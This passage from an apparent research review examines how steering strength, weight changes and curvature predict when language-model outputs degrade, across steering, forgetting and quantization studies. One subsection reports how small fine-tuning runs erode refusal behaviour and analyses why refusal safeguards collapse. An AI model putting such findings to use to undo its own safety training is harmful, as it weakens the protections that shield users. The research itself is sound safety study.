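where the average weights each token by its current probability. This average rises steadily with α, because its slope is the variance of M. A token gains probability until the average overtakes its own M, then loses it. Target tokens have a higher M, so they peak later than the others. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining, and those with the lowest M lose probability throughout.

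The target concept's total probability F never falls as α increases. Its rate of change is F(1 − F)g, where g is the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the other tokens. If g were constant, F would follow an exact sigmoid and rise from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.4/g. But g varies with α, which stretches or compresses the curve.

Whether this rise counts as a cliff depends on how rare the concept was at the start. With a constant gap g, the logits change steadily in both of the following cases. A concept that starts at one in a million reaches 10% after a distance of 11.6/g, more than twice the length of the rise that follows, while one that starts at 6% has almost no plateau.

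At very high steering strength, the theorem gives concepts other than the target a probability of zero, unless the concept contains a token with the highest or lowest M. One passage in the paper states that these concepts return to their unsteered probability, but the proof doesn't support that.

### Why the loss grows slowly at first

Near α = 0, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the loss rises by about

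½ × variance of M × α²,

with the variance averaged over contexts. The reason is that a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, so the slope there is zero. The variance is the second derivative. In the joy example, it is about 0.56, so steering at α = 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.003. Doubling the strength quadruples the damage.

The conclusion that steering always harms overall performance holds for a perfectly trained model, but a real model isn't at an exact minimum for every dataset. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues found that a small amount of steering sometimes improved their measure of task performance.

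The α² law also holds only for small α. In the simplified model, the loss eventually grows almost linearly and without limit, because the correct tokens keep losing probability to the few tokens with the highest M. Normalization prevents this in real transformers.

### Very strong steering makes the prompt irrelevant

Because each transformer block normalizes its input, what it adds to the hidden state has a limited size however large α becomes. After steering at some layer, the state at the end of the network is

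h + αv + R(α),

where h is the original state at the steered layer and R(α) collects what the later blocks add. Since h is fixed and R stays bounded, αv eventually dominates. The final normalization keeps only its direction, so the logits tend to

LN(±v)Wᵀ,

where LN is the normalization, W is now the output matrix, and the sign is that of α. The prompt no longer appears in the formula. The loss therefore levels off once the model gives nearly the same prediction everywhere.

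The paper doesn't test what this implies for endless answers. If the software also steers the tokens the model generates, the limiting probabilities are the same at every position. Greedy decoding would then repeat one token forever, or give an empty answer if that token were the stop token. Under sampling, the chance of stopping would be the same at every step, as in the earlier formula for answers that run on. At α = 200, the most likely tokens for models steered toward joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", so these models seem more likely to produce a stream of such words than to stop early.

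Normalization alone doesn't make the prompt's influence vanish suddenly. Suppose h has a length of 100 and v a length of 10, at right angles to it, and ignore the later blocks:

| Strength α | Angle between the steered state and v |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84° |
| 10 | 45° |
| 50 | 11° |
| 200 | 3° |

As α rises from 1.6 to 63, the hidden state goes from 10% to 90% of the way through its turn toward the steering vector. If the generated text breaks down over a much narrower range of α, the cause must lie in later layers or decoding.

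Weight changes don't generally share this limit. If only one matrix changes, the state at high strength tends toward the direction of ΔWh, which still depends on the input. A rank-one LoRA update is an exception, because its ΔWh has the same direction for every input, apart from its sign. If the weights of later blocks also grow, their outputs are no longer bounded and this argument doesn't apply.

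### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward 12 concepts, such as evil, joy, lying and math, and built most vectors from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't.

The prediction about loss had the strongest support. In every model, loss on a million tokens of web text rose in a U shape around a steering strength of α = 0 and leveled off at high strength. Steering models toward evil also lowered their accuracy on MMLU.

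The single-token plot shows the eight tokens with the highest probability at α = 200. As strength increased, the probability of most of them rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Selecting tokens this way misses any that had already risen and disappeared at lower strengths. The simplified theory also incorrectly predicts which tokens dominate at high strength in most layers. The dominant tokens had the most extreme values of M only when steering was applied to the last layer, where no further blocks transform the vector.

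The sigmoid prediction was less reliable. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. They report that the prediction held more often than not, and that the curves were cleaner for joy than for lying and more erratic in early layers. Sometimes punctuation became the most likely token, which led to degenerate text and pulled the curve away from a sigmoid.

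Some of the irregularity came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the concept seemed to appear, fade and then return as the strength increased. The early peak consisted largely of answers with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt with examples removed much of this peak.

The judge also counted any word related to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A useful answer and a string of related words can therefore both score high, so these curves don't show where the text breaks down.

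### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. For each prompt they used a pair of answers that differ in the target concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Let L₊ and L₋ be the model's losses on the two answers. Its preference for the concept, in log-odds, is

preference = L₋ − L₊.

They define utility from the total probability that the model gives to both answers, P = e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋), also in log-odds:

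utility = log(P / (1 − P)).

If steering makes the positive review more likely and the negative one less likely, preference rises. If it makes both less likely, utility falls.

The definition of utility is narrow because it counts only these two answers, and a prompt has many other good ones. With a loss of 1 per token, a 20-token answer has a probability of about two in a billion. Xu and colleagues allow the loss to be averaged over tokens, which avoids such tiny numbers, but utility still depends only on the two given texts. A steered model that writes a different, equally good review can therefore have lower utility.

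When Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B were steered with a vector, a LoRA update or an ordinary weight change, preference in each case first rose in nearly a straight line with strength m, then bent and flattened. Utility peaked near m = 0, declined gradually and then leveled off.

The experiment's design makes some of this similarity likely. The LoRA and weight changes affected a single matrix in one layer, and for a fixed text, the input to that matrix doesn't depend on m. All three methods therefore move that layer's state along a straight line for each input. A task vector that changes every layer doesn't move the state this way, so these results don't show that its curve has the same shape.

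### Does the decay curve explain the decline?

Xu and colleagues explain the decline with a manifold, a curved region where a layer's activations normally lie. Later layers learn to process activations near this region, and steering pushes the state away from it. They describe the resulting loss of validity, for positive m, by

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p).

D is highest at m₊, L sets how far validity extends, and p sets how fast it decays. Negative strengths have their own three numbers. In the fitted formulas,

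utility = βD(m) + b
preference = (am + c)D(m) + d,

where the remaining letters are also adjustable constants. Most of the fits had an R² above 0.95, where 1 means that the curve passes through every point.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers and can take very different shapes. When D peaks at zero, preference rises and levels off if p = 0.5, but rises, peaks and falls back if p = 1. The researchers also fitted D to the same curves it was supposed to explain, without separately measuring how far the activations were from the manifold.

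A more demanding test used curves fitted to training prompts to predict the results on new prompts. These are the R² values for AxBench, a set of concepts for testing steering, with all interventions trained by ordinary fine-tuning. A negative value means that the curve did worse than simply predicting the average:

| Intervention | Gemma preference | Gemma utility | Qwen preference | Qwen utility |
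|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | −4.25 | 0.61 | −12.03 | −3.07 |
| LoRA | −0.56 | 0.96 | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Vector | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

When Xu and colleagues fitted the same formulas directly to the new prompts, every R² in this table rose to at least 0.95. So the curves had a similar shape, but their parameters often didn't carry over to the new prompts. That makes sense for weight changes, because their effect depends on the input, whereas a vector applies the same shift to every prompt. The exact values are uncertain because there were only eight new examples per concept. On the other two datasets, most of the curves transferred well.

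D(m) describes a common pattern but doesn't establish why utility declines. If D peaks at m = 0, it also can't produce a cliff as defined here, because its fall from 90% to 10% takes at least 3.7 times the distance it took to fall to 90%, whatever the values of L and p. Written answers could still fail suddenly while utility declines gradually, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

One result suggests that steering along a manifold doesn't always make much difference. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models represent time spans from one day to 500 years. They compared straight steering paths with curved ones fitted to the models' average states, and scored how natural the steered states were. The two kinds of path scored about the same in 9 of 14 combinations of model and prompt type, but the curved path scored clearly better in Gemma2-2B when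 the prompts only implied the time span.

The manifold explanation could still be right for strong steering. Gupta and Shenk's paths connect states that the models actually produce, while strong steering pushes activations far beyond those states. Gupta and Shenk also didn't examine the quality of the text that steering produced.

### Sharp boundaries between stable regions

Older experiments found much more abrupt changes along lines in activation space. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer for two prompts, A for the first and B for the second. They then reran the first prompt, replacing A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

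For pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final state of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, jumped over a short distance and then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed almost linearly.

Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where different activations produce nearly the same output. They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models had almost linear curves, and the jumps became steeper with more training and in larger models. The larger models often had more layers, which may account for some of the difference. The team saw similar jumps in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

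Decoding can't cause these jumps, because the researchers measured a continuous distance before the model chose a token. The network itself turned a steady change at an early layer into an abrupt one at the end. The effect was weaker but still visible when they replaced the state after the seventh layer instead of the first.

A single unit switching on or off doesn't explain the jumps either. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign on the way between two prompts with different meanings, but the output seemed to cross only one boundary. Single switches also had little effect in the simpler networks that Lanzillotta and Hofmann studied.

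However, both ends of these lines are real activations, so the model works on either side of the jump. The experiment resembles interpolation between two working models more than steering, which can move a state far from anything the model normally produces. Strong steering might push a state across one of these boundaries, but Janiak and colleagues didn't test that.

Stable regions might also help explain the basins in weight space. Small weight changes shift hidden states slightly, and a model could keep giving the same answer as long as those states stay in the same regions. Researchers could test this by recording hidden states as the weights move along a random direction and checking whether the states leave their regions at the point where the benchmark score drops.

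### Measuring where the text breaks down

Measurements on fixed text, such as cross-entropy and utility, mostly worsen gradually. *Leverage Is Not Reach* reports the clearest abrupt failure in generated text, a collapse into repetition when steering through a single neuron. For whole-vector steering, the tested strengths are often too far apart to show whether failure is abrupt, as in Cao and colleagues' test of Qwen3.5-27B.

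*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) searches directly for the steering strength at which a model breaks down. It studies 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. For each one, it runs the fine-tuned and original versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at the first few tokens. Adding a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. For example, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers brought up cats when asked for a joke about a barista.

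The researchers set the strength by using a binary search to find the highest value at which the text still made sense. At each step, a second model judged whether the answers to 20 chat prompts were coherent. The search then tried a higher strength if they were and a lower one if they weren't.

Such a search estimates the onset but not the transition width, since it finds one threshold whether the text fails suddenly or gradually. It also relies on text staying incoherent once it becomes incoherent. If coherence fell and then partly recovered, the search could end on either side of the dip. Testing a few more strengths just below and above the threshold would give the width with little extra computation.

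Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend first finding the strength at which the output starts to concentrate on a few tokens or ignore the prompt, then searching only below it for the best balance between expressing the concept and preserving output quality. Their theory explains why such a limit exists, but finding it still requires testing. The peak for each token also depends on the prompt, so a strength that works for one prompt may be too high for another.

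Training the vector differently can limit the damage. Xu and colleagues propose SPLIT, which trains an intervention to keep the loss low on both answers in a pair and adds a penalty if its preference for the target answer is too small. They scored the results on AxBench for concept, instruction following and fluency, and combined the three scores into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. The maximum is 2:

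| Vector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning objective | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| RePS, an earlier preference-based method | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |

SPLIT also had the best combined score for both kinds of weight change in Qwen, but RePS scored slightly better for both in Gemma. A higher score means a better balance between steering and quality, but it doesn't show whether SPLIT moves the breaking point to a higher strength or makes the decline more gradual.

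Weight steering often worked better than activation steering in Fierro and Roger's experiments, and the reason is also unclear. Weight changes might do less harm because their effect on activations varies with the input, or because training found a better direction. Researchers could compare two paths from the same fine-tuned model, one that extends its task vector and one that adds the average activation difference the task vector causes. They would need to match the paths by the average size of the activation shift at the middle layer. If the text breaks down at about the same shift on both paths, the cause is probably the part of the change that is the same for every input. If the text stays coherent at larger shifts on the weight path, varying the change with the input probably helps.

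## Predicting the onset from curvature

Finding the onset along a linear path takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate a full set of answers at every value of α. A formula based only on measurements at the original weights would avoid most of this computation. The natural candidate uses curvature, which describes how quickly the loss bends upward there.

### The basic formula

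For small α, the loss on the path is approximately

L(θ + αδ) ≈ L(θ) + αgᵀδ + ½α²δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and H is the Hessian. At a minimum the slope gᵀδ is zero, so the loss rises by about ½α²δᵀHδ. Setting this equal to the largest acceptable rise, τ, gives the onset:

α* ≈ √(2τ/δᵀHδ)

With a curvature of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.1, α* is √(0.2/0.02), or about 3.2.

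Under this formula, the loss rises smoothly, without a cliff. In the example, the loss is above its starting value by 0.01 at α = 1, 0.04 at α = 2 and 0.16 at α = 4. To predict when a benchmark score falls, we also need to know how much the loss can rise before the score suffers, which we can't work out from curvature.

For random noise, products of different entries of δ average to zero and squares average to 1, so δᵀHδ averages to the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. Noise of size σ therefore raises the loss by ½σ² × trace(H) on average.

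The losses that Chen and colleagues measured for their small GPT-2 model allow a check. The rise of 0.08 at σ = 0.01 implies a trace of 1,600, which gives these predictions:

| Noise σ | Measured rise in loss | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 (used to find the trace) |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.72 |

The formula works while the damage is small, but by σ = 0.03 it misses three quarters of the rise.

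### Measuring curvature in a large model

With 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store, but the formula uses only the number δᵀHδ. One can compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ to get the slope along the path, and differentiate that slope with respect to the weights. The result is the vector Hδ, and its dot product with δ is the curvature.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is awkward in practice. Fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives. Finding the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature per unit length in the sharpest direction, can also take hundreds of products like Hδ. Most studies of this eigenvalue have therefore used models with around 10 million parameters.

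A simpler method for a single direction uses three losses:

δᵀHδ ≈ [L(θ + εδ) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εδ)]/ε²

If the loss is 2 at the original weights and 2.0025 at ε = 0.5 on either side, the curvature is 0.005/0.25 = 0.02. The step must be short enough for the quadratic formula to hold but long enough for the change to exceed rounding errors. At ε = 0.01, the loss in this example would rise by only one millionth.

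Kalra and colleagues instead measure how far a model can move along a training update before the loss exceeds its starting value. They double or halve a trial step until they bracket this point, then narrow the range by binary search. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They define the critical sharpness as 2 divided by the resulting step size. Because the method measures a distance directly, it includes higher-order effects that a second derivative at the starting point leaves out.

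For a quadratic loss, the limit on a gradient step is about 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. Earlier experiments that Kalra and colleagues cite found limits of up to 40/λ, 20 times as large, when curvature decreased during training.

### What the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices replace

Many studies replace H with a matrix that is easier to compute, such as the Gauss–Newton matrix. The loss can curve as the weights change because it is a nonlinear function of the logits, and because the logits are a nonlinear function of the weights. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first source of curvature and drops the second.

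Along a direction δ, each token's logit changes with α at some rate. The curvature given by this matrix is the variance of these rates across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, computed at each position in the text and then averaged over positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' formula for steering, ½ × variance of M × α², is the special case where the logits change exactly linearly.

The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on a token drawn from the model's own predictions. For language models with a softmax output, it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. The "empirical" Fisher uses tokens from a dataset instead of tokens drawn from the model. Both can be computed from first derivatives alone.

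If the model's probabilities match the data perfectly, the dropped curvature term averages to zero and the replacement is exact. Otherwise, the approximation omits the curvature of the logits, which is part of the network's nonlinear response.

Methods for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, simplify the curvature matrix further. K-FAC, described in *Align, Then Correct* (2026), builds each layer's matrix from one factor for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. According to *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization* (2026), the popular method GPTQ sets the output factor to the identity matrix, which treats all outputs as equally important. *SFMP* (2026) keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it ignores interactions between weights.

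The diagonal of the Hessian is enough to find the average effect of random noise, but the curvature it gives along a direction produced by training can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, and every entry of the 2 by 2 Hessian is 1. Raising both weights by 1 gives a curvature of 4, and raising one while lowering the other gives 0. The diagonal alone gives 2 in both cases.

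### Why a flat start can mislead

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that the quadratic formula is exact if H is evaluated at the right point between the start and the end of the move. Nobody knows in advance where that point is. The prediction therefore works only if curvature stays similar along the way, which it probably doesn't when a plateau is followed by a cliff.

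Softmax alone can cause this. Suppose the correct token has one serious competitor, and the correct token's logit margin over it shrinks by 1 for each unit of α. The table compares the α at which the loss has risen by 0.1 with the quadratic prediction, which here includes the small initial slope.

| Starting margin | Curvature at α = 0 | Predicted α | Actual α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
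| 5 | 0.0066 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 65 | 7.7 |

With a margin of 10, the correct token's probability is so close to 1 that both the slope and the curvature almost vanish. The formula predicts an onset at 65, but the rival overtakes the correct token at 10. The prediction is therefore worst for the decisions with the widest margins, which also have the longest plateaus. Measuring the margin and its rate of change would give the exact answer here, because the margin shrinks linearly.

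The margin can also bend in a real network. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, followed the margins of individual facts while fine-tuning language models with LoRA. They measured how each margin responded to small changes in the weights and used these measurements to predict the effects of other small changes, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on the same first-order model failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times as large as any on which they had validated the first-order model.

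Measuring more derivatives wouldn't solve this problem in general. Su and Zhang prove that two smooth systems can have the same derivatives near the starting point, up to any chosen order, and still behave differently later.

They did find a useful warning sign. For each fact, they compared the margin's distance from zero with a measure of how much the responses changed during a run. One of their bounds on the chance of forgetting ignored this change, and it failed in 14 of 112 conditions. All 14 failures involved facts for which the change was at least as large as the distance. A stricter bound that excluded such facts held in every condition. On a linear path, the equivalent would be to measure a margin's slope at several values of α and extrapolate only where the slope is steady.

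### Slopes, rare tokens and rescaled weights

The formula also assumes that the model starts at a minimum, where the slope is zero. This is a poor assumption for data unlike the training data or a skill the model hasn't fully learned. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise predicts that curvature dominates forgetting only when the original model is close to optimal on the skill it should retain. In the example with a curvature of 0.02, a slope of +0.05 moves the predicted onset from 3.2 to 1.5, and a slope of −0.05 moves it to 6.5. The slope is much easier to measure than the curvature, so there is little reason to leave it out.

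Average loss can also hide a failure at the stop token, as it can in measurements of a loss barrier. Researchers can compute the curvature for the stop token alone, but if the model gives that token a probability near 1, the estimate will have the saturation problem shown in the table above.

Rescaling the weights causes a different problem. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that a network can become arbitrarily sharp without any change in its function. For the earlier network v × ReLU(w), with a target of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at v = 1 and w = 1. At v = 0.01 and w = 100, the output is the same, but the eigenvalue is about 10,000.

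Sharpness is therefore a doubtful measure for comparing different models. It is less of a problem for predicting the effect of a particular change. If we rescale a task vector together with the weights, δᵀHδ stays the same, but random noise of a fixed size really does more damage to the rescaled network, because an error in v is now multiplied by 100.

### Curvature and forgetting

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of the quadratic formula in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pre-trained models with 60 million parameters on 12 to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code at different learning rates. For each run, they computed ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights from fine-tuning, and compared it with the measured rise in loss on pre-training text.

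The formula usually overestimated the rise. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but its overestimates grew as the learning rate increased. It was also less accurate for models trained on more tokens. So it would predict too early an onset for these fine-tuning runs, but it predicts too late a large rise in loss for random noise in the small GPT-2 model. A safety factor tuned on one kind of direction could therefore fail on another.

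Lower curvature was still associated with less forgetting. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that minimizes the loss after a small harmful change to the weights. SAM lowered the curvature in the fine-tuning direction. Among models that had learned the code equally well, the loss on pre-training text rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with ordinary training. In OLMo-2-1B, using SAM only for a final stage of 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting after math fine-tuning by 31%, but it didn't help after fine-tuning on music data.

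Forgetting depends on the direction and length of the move as well as the curvature at the start. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each. Runs from the same model began with the same Hessian and reached the same fine-tuning loss, but those with higher learning rates forgot more. The researchers also tested points on the short lines between successive steps of OLMo-1B's fine-tuning. The angle between the original and current hidden states grew almost linearly along these lines, while the fine-tuning loss followed a convex curve.

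Kalra and colleagues applied their distance measure to forgetting in OLMo-2 7B. They computed updates from mixtures of math and pre-training text, and measured how far the model could move along each update before its loss on various tasks rose. A mixture with about 70% pre-training text allowed the longest step without harming any task. They then trained the model on different mixtures for a billion tokens each, and about 60% pre-training text gave the best balance between math and general knowledge. The estimate made before training was therefore close to the best mixture, though it didn't predict when during training a skill would fail.

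### Curvature and quantization

Rounding the weights also moves a model by a known amount, which makes quantization a good test of sensitivity. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They estimated the trace of its Hessian by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v. While the learning rate was constant, the trace stayed steady and quantization error grew only slightly. Both rose sharply when the learning rate fell. Runs with very different amounts of data ended with similar quantization errors.

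Quantization moved models trained at higher learning rates farther in weight space, but their loss rose less because they were in flatter regions. Distance alone would have wrongly predicted that their loss would rise more.

In these results, a falling learning rate made models more fragile. This also counts against one explanation for the widening basin in Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2 model, which is that a falling learning rate made the later checkpoints more robust.

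Urdshals, Lau and colleagues came closer to predicting an onset in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They quantized checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using fewer and fewer levels. The loss curves bent noticeably once the loss had risen by about 0.5, so they recorded the number of levels at which each checkpoint reached that point.

They compared this number with the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller. The volume is roughly proportional to ε raised to the power of the coefficient. For an ordinary quadratic minimum, the coefficient is half the number of weights. Directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss lower the coefficient.

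Urdshals and colleagues found that the critical number of levels rose linearly with the estimated coefficient for each model in their main results, with an R² of 0.98. But the fits leave out some checkpoints, and the theory applies to very small rises in loss, whereas a rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by 1.65. They argue that directions with no effect matter more than the curvature of the others. Their estimate comes from sampling weights around the model, so, like critical sharpness, it covers a region of finite size.

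### Curvature and the loss of safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, used the Fisher matrix F to predict which fine-tuning tasks make a model less safe. They estimated F from 100 safe answers, compressed it by random projection, and computed the score ΔᵀFΔ for the weight change Δ from each of seven datasets. With full fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the score was clearly higher for most of the datasets that made the models harmful. One exception was a selection of ordinary instructions. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harm. Because the score requires the finished weight change, researchers can use it to flag a model before testing it with harmful requests, but not before fine-tuning.

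The paper also derives a lower bound on the early loss of alignment that grows as the fourth power of training time. If fine-tuning begins at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of its own loss can bend the path toward them. The distance moved into those directions then grows as time squared, and the damage grows as that distance squared, which gives the fourth power. Along a fixed line the path can't bend, so this argument doesn't imply that damage grows as the fourth power of α. The experiments didn't test the exponent.

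In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a case where refusals failed despite low curvature. Safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. By the basic formula, the onset should be about ten times as far away. But after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them.

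Saturation could explain this. Guo and colleagues built their Fisher matrix from the gradients of the refusal's log-probability. Once a model is nearly certain to refuse, these gradients are tiny, so the matrix looks flat however easily fine-tuning can undo the refusal. The same effect could account for part of their main finding, that fine-tuning made one matrix in the last layer 11.2 times as sharp for safety but only 1.2 times as sharp for science questions. When refusals become less likely, their gradients grow, so the higher curvature may be a result of the failure as well as a cause.

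Guo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on curvature. After fine-tuning, the logits for refusal words still rose through the layers, but those for compliance words rose higher. Swapping hidden states between the safe and fine-tuned models suggested that the outcome changed mainly in the last layer. The margin between the two groups' logits might therefore give a better warning than the Fisher matrix.

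### Cliffs across training runs

*Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses the word "cliff" for a different kind of sudden change. It compares how much models learn and forget under various training recipes and finds two regimes. In the first, forgetting increases gradually with learning. In the second, recipes switch from learning without forgetting to "catastrophic forgetting without improvements in learning".

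The paper proposes Scale Invariant Balancing (SIB), which uses Dinh and colleagues' observation. Before fine-tuning, SIB rescales the weights to move the model to a flatter region without changing the function it computes. This improves the balance where forgetting is gradual. Where there is a cliff, methods for preventing forgetting make little difference. A companion paper, *SIB*, instead describes the second regime as one where ordinary fine-tuning causes no forgetting, so SIB has little to improve. Both descriptions could be right if ordinary fine-tuning stops before the cliff.

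These cliffs appear between separate training runs rather than along one line in weight space. A slightly higher learning rate can send training in another direction or much farther from the start, so a sudden change in behavior between two recipes doesn't imply a sudden change on the line between the resulting models. Researchers could test for one by taking the last recipe that works and the first that fails, then evaluating points along the line from the original model to each trained model.

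### Early damage, fragility and the onset

Curvature is best at predicting the early rise in loss along a known direction. It also helps explain why some checkpoints are more fragile than others, as long as the comparison accounts for how far each one moves. There is no good evidence that it predicts where written answers start to fail. Lanzillotta and Hofmann similarly warn that local approximations of this kind give little information about flatness at finite distances.

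The basic formula could still face a fair test without anyone having to choose τ. If a score starts to fall at the same rise in loss in every direction, and the quadratic formula holds up to that point, then the onsets in two directions should satisfy

α*₁/α*₂ = √(curvature₂/curvature₁).

A direction with four times the curvature should fail at half the distance. Researchers could test this by measuring the curvature and the onset for random noise, a task vector and a longer fine-tuning direction in the same model. If the onsets match the predicted ratios, one sweep would be enough to calibrate predictions for other directions. If they don't, plotting the score against the measured loss would show which assumption failed. If scores fall at the same loss in every direction, the quadratic formula would be at fault. If they fall at different losses, even a perfect forecast of the loss couldn't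 locate the onset.

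## Predicting the onset from weight statistics and noise tests

Some predictors need even less information than curvature does because they compare δ with the original weights without running the model. Noise tests run copies of the model with random weight changes instead of changes along the direction of interest. Both approaches can forecast perplexity or rank models in some settings, but neither has reliably located the α at which written answers fail.

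### The size of the change in each layer

The same change should matter more in a layer with small weights than in one with large weights. A natural measure is therefore the relative change in each layer l:

t_l = α‖δ_l‖/‖W_l‖

W_l is the layer's weight matrix, δ_l is the part of δ that changes it, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, use this measure to predict the damage from quantization:

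rise in perplexity ≈ Σ a_l t_l²

The constant a_l describes how sensitive the model is to changes in layer l and doesn't depend on the quantization method. For example, a 10% change in a layer with a constant of 10 adds 0.10 to the perplexity, while a 20% change in a layer with a constant of 1 adds only 0.04.

The predicted rise grows as α² on a linear path, so the prediction is the quadratic curvature formula with a single curvature value for each layer. The predictions for Llama-3.1-8B were accurate from about 3 to 8 bits per weight but failed below that. The theorem also assumes that all directions within a layer are about equally harmful. This may be reasonable for rounding errors, which often resemble random noise, but it means that the predicted rise is the same for a worst-case direction as for a random one.

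Studies of merging also suggest that the size of a weight change alone is a weak predictor. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) tested 28 measures for predicting whether a merge succeeds. Twelve of them, based on gradients and on which directions the training changed, had most of the predictive power. The lengths of the task vectors and the angles between them added little. Cao and colleagues' weight-conflict measures also failed to predict merging damage, although their test had only 28 pairs and could have missed a moderate effect.

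### The largest singular value

Two changes with the same Frobenius norm can affect a layer very differently. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. The strength of each part is a singular value. The largest one, σ₁, limits how much a change can alter the layer's output, as *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) shows:

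‖αδ_l x‖ ≤ α σ₁(δ_l) ‖x‖

Random noise with σ = 0.003 added to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 12.3, but its largest singular value is about 0.38 because the noise spreads over thousands of directions. A rank-one change with the same norm has a largest singular value of 12.3, so its worst-case effect is 32 times as large.

The ratio σ₁/‖δ_l‖ measures how concentrated a change is. It is 1 for a single direction and about 0.03 for this noise. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) uses this ratio and two related measures to compare three ways of training vision-language models, and finds that ordinary fine-tuning produces the most concentrated updates.

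The concentration of a weight change can reveal a problem that its norm misses. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a training run that later became unstable with a healthy one. At step 15,000, while the loss was still falling, the unstable run's recent weight change had 104% of the healthy run's norm but only 51% of its stable rank (‖δ_l‖²/σ₁²), so the largest singular value was roughly 46% higher. This is a useful warning sign during training, but the bound applies to one layer at a time and doesn't show whether real inputs point in the harmful direction or whether later layers respond to the change.

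### New directions that overtake the old ones

Low-rank updates are concentrated in a few directions, so they can add a direction to a weight matrix that is stronger than most of its original ones. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) calls such a direction an intruder dimension if it is nearly orthogonal to all the original singular directions. In one LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on math, scaling the top intruder dimension in each matrix by 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

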